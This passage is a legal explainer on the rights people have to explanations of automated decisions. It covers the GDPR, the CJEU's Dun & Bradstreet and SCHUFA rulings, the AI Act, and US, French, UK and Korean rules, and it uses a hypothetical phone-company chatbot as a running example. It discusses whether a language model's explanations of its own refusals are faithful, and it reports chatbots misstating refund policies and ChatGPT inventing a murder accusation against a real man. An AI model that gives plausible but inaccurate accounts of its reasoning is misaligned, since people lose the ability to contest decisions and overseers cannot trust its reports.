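The phone company's customer could turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to find out why the company refused the contract, since a notice that the chatbot is a machine does not explain the refusal. The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since May 2018. Scholars argued for years over whether it gives people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that it does, in a case about a refused phone contract.

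### The wording behind the dispute

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

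Article 15 lets people ask a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, what it holds about them. If the controller makes automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that controllers must provide without being asked.

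None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears in the preamble, where Recital 71 lists the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation" of decisions made by algorithms. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital. They also distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. Controllers have to provide the information under Articles 13 and 14 before there is any decision to explain, so "the logic involved" could only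 mean how the system works in general. They thought the phrase should mean the same thing in Article 15. On their reading, the phone company would only have to tell the customer that it scores applicants on payment history and employment.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in a 2017 paper, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that an explanation of how a system works can be kept separate from an explanation of a particular decision. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who knows how it works and which data it received can work out why it gave a particular result. For example, the phone company's calculation, 60 − 15 + 2 = 47, describes both the rule and the refusal. The argument is weaker for a language model that picks its words partly at random, since the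 same application could lead to an offer on one run and a refusal on the next.

### A refused contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she sought an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied.

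CK challenged that decision, and the court hearing her case appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

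The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced (paragraph 57). This covers both kinds of explanation that Wachter and her co-authors had distinguished. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it, so the rights in Article 22 would not fully protect them. The Court cited Recital 71 in support but based the right on Article 15, which is binding.

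The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The expert's list would therefore have been insufficient without some explanation in plain language.

The person must also be able to understand which of their data the controller used, however complicated the calculation (paragraph 61). This seriously constrains anyone who uses an opaque model for such decisions, because they have the same duty to explain even though an explanation is harder to produce.

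The Court suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result (paragraph 62), which is fairly easy to provide. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell after denying that the GDPR required any explanation of individual decisions. The Court left the Austrian court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough, so providing one doesn't guarantee compliance.

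With its one-line formula, the phone company could comply in a few sentences: "We used two facts about you, one missed payment in the past two years and one full year in your current job. They gave you 47 points, and we require 50. Without the missed payment you would have had 62." If the company used the neural network that flagged addresses, it could not comply by sending the weights. A letter that mentioned only the late payments might give a true counterfactual, but it would probably fall short under paragraph 61 because the customer could not tell that the company had also used their address.

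### Trade secrets, and who can check the explanation

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that the right of access has to be balanced against other people's rights, including trade secrets. But a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must hand the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 to 76). Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that this conflicts with the GDPR, which requires the authority or court to weigh the interests case by case.

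The court hearing CK's case had also asked whether she must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU did not require this much. She can check the agency's data about her under the general right of access, but if the method is secret, perhaps only an authority or a court could compare the explanation with the program. Such a check would still be much better than relying on the company's word alone.

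The case also shows how slow the process can be. The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and CK had won a final ruling more than five years before the CJEU gave its answer. Few customers would persist for so long, as Edwards and Veale warned.

### When a score is itself a decision

CK claimed her explanation from the credit agency, although the phone operator had turned her down. The legal basis for claiming it from the agency comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The agency told her roughly how it calculated scores but kept the factors and their weights secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

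The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption permitted this kind of scoring. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, perhaps nobody would have owed OQ a proper explanation. SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender would have made one without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score.

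If the phone company bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone below 50, it would be drawing strongly on the score, and the customer could ask the agency for an explanation, as CK did. If the company's staff looked at each application and often overruled the score, the agency could argue that the score was not a decision. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If the phone company used its own scoring program, it would owe the explanation itself.

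### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The table compares this right with the one under the GDPR.

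| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Those that rest solely on automated processing | Those based on the system's output, even if a person makes the final decision |
| Which programs? | Any program that processes personal data, including a simple formula | High-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, but not those for critical infrastructure |
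| Who must explain? | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer |
| What must they explain? | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision-making procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 is most useful where a person makes the final decision. If a clerk at the phone company read the neural network's refusal score of 0.8, considered the application properly and then refused it, the company could argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 15(1)(h) did not apply. The customer could still rely on Article 86. But if the company used the short formula that its staff had written, the customer could rely only on the GDPR, because such a formula is not AI under the Act.

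Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the customer would normally rely on the GDPR after a fully automated refusal. The customer loses little by this, because no judgment like *Dun & Bradstreet* has settled how much detail the "clear and meaningful explanations" required by Article 86 must contain.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus delayed Article 86

The Digital Omnibus on AI became law in July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744 and postponed most duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the AI Act from those duties, and its official start date still appears to be 2 August 2026.

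It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. Read literally, Article 86 already covers credit scoring, because it refers to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. A company could argue that a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which is in the chapter that the Omnibus largely postponed, so no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and Article 86 has nothing to cover before then. The literal reading fits the wording of Article 86 better, but it has the odd result that the right starts 16 months before the duties that support it.

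Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for deployers' duty under Article 26(11) to tell people about high-risk AI systems. A customer who doesn't know that a neural network scored their application is unlikely to ask what role it played. The company may not yet have the vendor's instructions for interpreting the scores either. So even if Article 86 already applies, it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Act's exception for older systems could delay its effect further.

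### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed a second set of amendments in November 2025, this time to the GDPR. They would have reworded Article 22 to let companies automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would have helped the phone company, which now has to argue that it needs a program to turn applicants down when a clerk could do the same calculation. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned the existing structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

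Governments in the Council, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, seem to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. In June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said the AI and GDPR halves of the package had "diverged sharply", with a provisional deal only on AI. Article 22 keeps its original wording unless the EU adopts an amendment.

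Even the Commission's version mainly concerned when companies may automate decisions. A customer rejected through an automated decision could still have used Article 15 to ask for the logic involved.

### The refusal and the refund message

The refusal is probably an automated decision. No employee looked at the application, and Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. A phone contract paid monthly is a small form of credit. The company might object that losing one phone contract is not significant enough. The CJEU did not examine that point separately in *Dun & Bradstreet*, but it applied the right to a €10 contract without suggesting that the amount was too small.

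The explanation has to describe the scoring program, since the chatbot only passed on the result.

The refund message probably falls outside Article 22, even though it cost the customer money. The chatbot misstated the company's policy and could have said the same thing to anyone. It did not evaluate the customer or determine what they were entitled to. The customer could argue that the CJEU interprets "decision" broadly, since it counted a score as one, but that score was an evaluation of OQ and largely determined whether she got a loan.

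If the customer later asked for a refund, however, and the chatbot rejected the claim without human involvement, that would be a decision about a particular person. Losing one application fee might still not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

The customer could still use the general right of access to request a copy of the chat containing the refund message, since a chat linked to their account is probably personal data. If the company had kept the conversation, the copy would prove that the chatbot wrote "refundable", but it would not explain why.

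### Whether a chatbot's own reasons could satisfy the Court

The question becomes harder if the company uses the language model instead of the scoring program to decide who gets a contract. The company would then have to explain the model's decision. It could prompt the model to explain the decision and send the customer the output, such as "Your payment history is not reliable enough." This is concise and easy to understand, as the GDPR requires.

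But the explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the agency had given CK information that suggested good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal apparently found the opposite. The CJEU held that the agency had to explain how it had obtained the "actual" result. A chatbot's self-explanation that is merely plausible would have much the same defect as the agency's information.

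Citing regulators' guidelines, the Court said that controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, so a company could argue that the Court does not expect it to describe the computation. If payment history was the decisive criterion, "your payment history is not reliable enough" might be enough. But the company doesn't know whether it was decisive. Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's principles, including transparency, and the explanation a model generates is poor evidence of how it reached a decision.

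The company could test the explanation by running the application again without the missed payment. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 95 of 100 runs and the altered one in 5. The company could then truthfully tell the customer that the missed payment made the difference in nearly all runs. But if the refusals fell only from 60 to 40, the company could not give an honest explanation without adding that the outcome was partly a matter of chance. It would find that hard to defend to the customer or to a regulator.

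A language model's untested explanation of its own output therefore probably fails the Court's standard. A tested explanation might pass, but the company would be relying more on the test than on the explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet* was about credit scoring, so these conclusions about language models are still inferences from that judgment.

### False statements about people

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, whether or not anyone makes a decision with them. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has used this rule against OpenAI. Its *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes the complaint of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block it only by blocking everything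 about him. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to disclose what data it processed about him and where they came from.

A second complaint, described in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), concerns a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It invented a story in which he was a convicted murderer. According to noyb's case record, the story said he had murdered two of his own children and tried to kill a third. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it had since added online search to the version of ChatGPT in the complaint, making it more accurate.

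Neither complaint depends on Article 22. Correcting a date of birth does not require knowing why the model got it wrong, and the man accused of murder presumably cares more about stopping the story than about its cause. The request for the source of the data is closer to a request for an explanation. A model's weights do not record which text a statement came from, and an invented statement may have no source. OpenAI can argue that the GDPR requires only reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data. The regulator will then have to decide whether blocking an output or adding a search function is enough.

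The accuracy rule would help if the chatbot misreported the customer's score as 37, but it would not help with the refund message, because the company's fee policy is not data about the customer.

Both complaints ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI's European establishment is in Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed the 2024 complaint as pending in late 2025, and the Norwegian one was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it.

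### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted sooner. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the 2024 decision as the only final GDPR enforcement decision of its kind in Europe.

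On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision. The Garante had accused OpenAI of failing to report a data breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, giving people inadequate privacy information, not checking users' ages and not running an earlier information campaign. The transparency charge concerned OpenAI's privacy policy, so OpenAI would not have had to explain ChatGPT's answers even if the Garante had won.

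The court did not examine any of these charges. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by then. The court disagreed. Relying on an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, the court concluded that any case without a final decision should have gone to Ireland.

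Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga criticise this in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment in Ireland, in which case no authority can. They also warn that other companies could do the same by opening an EU office before a regulator decides. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried and presumes, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), that the Irish authority will take up the charges. The court's rule has the advantage of certainty, since regulators would not have to argue over whether an infringement had ended before deciding who should handle it. But Christakis and Monga's worry seems justified for the data breach, which happened four days before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary.

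In June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. In late November, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* listed no appeal after the annulment.

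## Duties to give reasons outside the European Union

Many duties to give reasons apply to a kind of decision, such as refusing someone credit, whether a clerk, a formula or a neural network made it. American credit law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, the decade in which the early expert system MYCIN was developed. Newer laws in Colorado, California, the UK and South Korea apply only to automation or AI, and some require less explanation.

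### Refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A creditor can't just say that someone failed to reach the qualifying score, so a letter that said only "Your score is 47, and we require 50" would break the rule. The regulation treats any right to pay later as credit, so it probably covers a phone contract if the company bills customers after they use the service.

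The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. This is close to a requirement of faithfulness, but the creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. The creditor must name a factor even if its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant. If the company's neural network rejected an application mainly because of a flagged address, the letter would have to mention the address but not justify using it.

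The commentary describes two ways of picking the principal reasons from a scoring system. The creditor can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the phone company had these figures:

| | Points for missed payments | Points for years in current job |
|---|---|---|
| This customer | −15 | +2 |
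| Average applicant who only just passed | −18 | +9 |
| Average of all applicants | −6 | +8 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the customer scored higher on missed payments but 7 points lower on time in the job, so the letter would give time in the job as the reason. Compared with all applicants, the customer scored 9 points lower on missed payments and 6 points lower on time in the job, so the letter would list missed payments first. Both letters would be accurate and probably lawful, but they would suggest different remedies. Shapley values also depend on the baseline used for comparison.

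A language model that decided on contracts itself would have no points to compare. As under the GDPR, the company would have to test the reasons the model wrote before it could safely pass them on. Regulation B has no exception for systems that are hard to explain, and the creditor is responsible for a false or missing reason even if another firm supplied the model.

A chatbot can also trigger the duty by accident. If a creditor evaluates an enquirer's details and says it would not approve them, the CFPB treats this as refusing an application. So if a customer mentions a missed payment and asks whether to apply, and the chatbot replies that the company would turn them down, the company may owe them a notice with reasons. A third party, such as a comparison website, might deliver notices for several lenders. If the website's chatbot garbled a lender's reasons, the lender would not be liable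 under the commentary, provided it had supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes.

### The guidance that the CFPB withdrew

The CFPB used to explain how the rule applied to opaque models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told creditors that they owed applicants specific reasons even if they used complex algorithms. In a second circular, in 2023, it told creditors using AI not to rely on the reasons listed in a sample form if those were not the real ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

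The duty did not change, because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B. Under the regulation's notes on its sample forms, ticking the closest reason is still not enough if the creditor used a different factor. But enforcement has weakened. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the bureau has dropped most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Applicants themselves can still sue creditors.

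In 2023 the bureau also published a report on chatbots in consumer finance, which warned that banks' chatbots could give customers wrong information. The report is not on the list of withdrawn guidance, but it was a survey of risks and created no duty to explain a chatbot's answers.

### Colorado drops the duty to give reasons

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have extended a duty like Regulation B's to housing, employment and other areas. A business that used AI in an unfavourable decision would have had to give the principal reasons and explain how and how much the AI had contributed. Colorado replaced the Act on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

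The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the business must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. The customer can then ask for the technology's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The law does not expressly require the business to give the customer the principal reasons for its decision.

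Under the law, customers can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, though the business has to offer this review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". The employee who does the review must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the technology's output, so the law guarantees the reviewer more of an explanation than the customer.

If a language model had made the decision, the business could easily describe the model's role ("An AI model assessed your application, and we followed its recommendation"), but it would find it much harder to give a reviewer the principal factors. The law does not cover a chatbot that only provides information if nobody intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. Passing on a decision does not count as making one either. The phone company's scoring program might also fall outside the law,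 because telecommunications is not among the areas covered, unless the contract counts as a lending service. Even if the program fell outside the law, the company would still owe the customer reasons under Regulation B.

The business that uses the technology is responsible for its notices, but only the state can hold it to account. The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give businesses 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) add that the law voids contract clauses that would make someone else, such as a vendor, pay for a business's own discriminatory use of such technology.

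The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt rules on what the notices must contain. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that parts of the October draft go beyond the statute (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the AI company xAI had challenged the law in court, which could delay it.

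### California asks about the logic

California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), but they are closer to a right to an explanation. Before using such technology for a significant decision, a business must tell people how the technology processes their personal information to reach one. Afterwards, anyone can ask about the logic, and the answer must enable them to understand how the technology processed their information to produce its output about them. The business must also say how it used the output, though it can withhold trade secrets.

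California's rules apply to fewer systems than Colorado's because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a clerk understood the score, weighed it with other information and had the power to overrule it, the company would owe no explanation. In Colorado, the score need only be more than a trivial factor in the decision. Zweifel-Keegan also points out that California's rules apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers. Significant decisions include those on loans and instalment plans, so a phone contract that spread the cost of a handset might qualify, while one for calls and data alone might not.

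A company that let a language model refuse customers on its own would struggle to comply with these rules. It would have to explain how the model processed the particular customer's information, and a plausible reason written by the model would not explain that. The state's privacy agency or attorney general would enforce the rules, since the privacy law lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

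### When an explanation decides whether software is a medical device

In the United States, whether software for clinicians is regulated as a medical device can depend on whether it explains its recommendations. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that uses medical information to support a clinician's decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them.

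*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this test. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software and what data they used. It also recommends that the software give clinicians relevant facts about the patient and point out missing information. These recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether its workings are secret.

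One of the FDA's examples is a program trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the test because clinicians can't tell which information it used, whether its training data suit their patients or which variables most influenced its suggestions. Software for urgent decisions also fails, however good its explanations, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check them. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when people could check them easily.

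The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as one possible basis for recommendations, and never mentions language models. Covington (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, although the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

MYCIN might have passed the independent-review test, because a physician could inspect the rules behind its advice. A language model could cite a treatment guideline and list the facts about the patient that match it. The physician could check both without understanding the network, which seems to be the test's purpose. But in the mammogram example, the FDA also expects clinicians to learn which variables influenced the recommendation, and a model that produced its recommendation first and found a guideline afterwards might list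 the wrong variables. Software that makes such recommendations to patients counts as a device even if it explains them, though the FDA does not enforce its requirements for some low-risk functions.

Software that fails the test is not banned, but the manufacturer has to treat it as a device, and for many devices that means giving the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, explores what this evidence should be for generative AI but proposes no change in policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the approach, which resembles how doctors qualify. Developers would test the finished product on matters such as clinical knowledge, false confidence and recognising emergencies, then confirm the results in more realistic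 settings and perhaps keep monitoring it in use. Software aimed at patients could get a higher risk rating because they cannot check its output, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comment period closed on 19 October and that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Most of the 1,000 or more AI devices the agency has authorised do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. One exception, cleared in December 2025, uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for treatment. The phone company's chatbot could similarly pass on the result of a formula.

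Under American law, the developer of a tool for clinicians must either explain the tool's recommendations well enough for clinicians to check them or satisfy the FDA's rules for devices. Alex John London argues that tested reliability can justify using an opaque system. His argument has more legal support in medicine than in credit, where an accurate model doesn't excuse a lender from giving reasons.

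### French public bodies

France is in the EU, but its rules for public bodies come from national law. Since 1979, French authorities have had to give written reasons, in law and in fact, for many kinds of unfavourable decisions about individuals. A 2016 law, the *Loi pour une République numérique*, added a duty for decisions based on algorithms. The authority must state in the decision that it used one and, if the person asks, explain the rules and how it applied them. A 2017 decree lists what the explanation has to cover:

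- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed, and where they came from
- its parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to this person
- the operations it carried out.

Suppose a town used the phone company's formula to decide who gets a subsidised phone contract. It would have to tell the customer that one missed payment had lowered their score by 15 points, which Regulation B does not require. The duty also applies when an official makes the final decision with the algorithm's help, whereas the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet* covers only automated decisions.

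In 2018 France's Constitutional Council limited decisions that rest on an algorithm alone. The authority making such a decision must control and understand the system well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled the person's case. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose without revealing a protected secret. Colorado, by contrast, lets a business withhold a trade secret if it tells the customer it is doing so.

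A language model's weights can stay fixed after training, so it does not necessarily revise its own rules. But the town could not explain, in terms a resident would understand, which parameters led to a particular refusal, so it probably could not let the model decide alone. If an official decided with the model's help, the town would still owe the explanation on request. It could use a chatbot to explain the formula's result if the explanation was accurate. The town is accountable in every case, and a resident can challenge it in the administrative courts.

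### The UK and South Korea

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed such decisions unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

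The Act does not say that this information must include reasons. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, as in the EU, but *Dun & Bradstreet* does not bind British courts, which may choose to follow it. If they do, a company that let a language model refuse applicants would face the same difficulty as in the EU; otherwise, a general description of how the model assesses applications might be enough. Either way, the duty falls on the organisation that controls the data, even if a chatbot passes on the result.

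South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes loan-screening systems. Businesses that provide these systems must plan how to explain the result and the main criteria behind it, and how to outline the training data, but only as far as this is technically feasible. A provider whose system uses a language model could therefore say that nobody can identify the criteria behind a particular refusal, an answer that would not satisfy Regulation B.

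The duty applies to firms that develop AI or offer services built on it. If the phone company only used a vendor's scoring system internally, it might count as the vendor's customer, and the duty would then fall on the vendor. The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's privacy law covers some of the cases the Act leaves out. Since March 2024, it has let people ask the organisation that made a fully automated decision to explain it.

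If all these laws applied to the customer who scored 47, the least that each would require about the reasons might look like this:

| Law | What the customer would learn |
|---|---|
| Regulation B | "We refused your application because of your length of employment." |
| Colorado, from 2027 | "We refused your application. A scoring program assessed it, and we followed the score." |
| California, from 2027, on request | "The program gave you points for your payment history and time in your job. You scored 47, and we refuse everyone below 50." |
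| France, for a public body, on request | "You started with 60 points, lost 15 for one missed payment recorded by your bank and gained 2 for one year in your job." |
| UK | "A program refused your application. You can ask a person to look at it again." If the customer asks about the logic: "It considers payment history and employment." |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | "The main criteria are payment history and time in your current job." |

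## Liability when no one can explain the answer

Duties to give reasons would help the customer more with the refused contract than with the lost fee. To get the fee back, the customer needs the company to be liable, meaning that it has a legal duty to compensate for harm. A company may be liable even when nobody can explain its chatbot's answer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered a company to pay in a very similar case, without asking how its chatbot worked.

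### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and that day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the website's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two full-price flights and applied for a partial refund, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link in its reply.

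Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

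Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that:

- the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement
- this reliance led to a loss.

A screenshot of the chat and the airline's own web page were enough to show that the statement was wrong. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so he found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the statement. Moffatt said an employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. The airline offered no other figure, and Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of one. He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02.

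The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked to reach its decision. Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of program the chatbot was, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt consulted it before the release of ChatGPT, so it may well have been an older, scripted program. The decision does not bind courts, but its reasoning would apply just as well to a language model, because it concerns what the airline told a customer.

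The finding of negligence is the one another company could most easily avoid. Air Canada could not justify the contradiction between its chatbot and its web page, and the decision mentions no evidence that it had tested the chatbot. A company with a good test record could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the error was rare and unpredictable. If a court agreed, the customer would bear the loss. The model's opacity would then help the company, but only if the company had been careful in other ways.

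### The refund promise

The phone company's customer has a similar claim. The company told them that the fee was refundable, they paid it, and the company kept it. They would have to show that they would not have applied if they had known the fee was non-refundable, and asking about a refund before paying is good evidence of that. They would also need a record of the chat. The AI Act does not require the company to keep one, so the case could depend on whether the customer took a screenshot.

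The company might point to a notice in the chat window, but "You are interacting with an AI system" gives the customer no particular reason to doubt an answer about fees. A prominent warning to check the price list before paying would give them a reason, and a court might then find it less reasonable to have relied on the chatbot, so a warning meant to protect customers could weaken their claims. If the promise of a refund had become part of the customer's contract with the company, the customer could avoid arguing about whether the company took enough care, because a party that breaks a contract is usually liable however careful it was.

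### When the claimant has to prove a defect

Proof is harder in claims about defective products. Suppose the phone company's chatbot tells another customer that it is safe to keep charging a phone with a swollen battery, and the battery catches fire and burns the customer's hand. One bad reply may not prove that the chatbot is defective. The company and the model's developer hold the best evidence, such as test results, instructions and earlier complaints. The customer could not interpret the model's weights even with access to them.

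The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, addresses this problem for products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring an older chatbot under the new rules.

Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, even if people only use it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on the product. The injured customer might therefore have claims against both the phone company and the model's developer.

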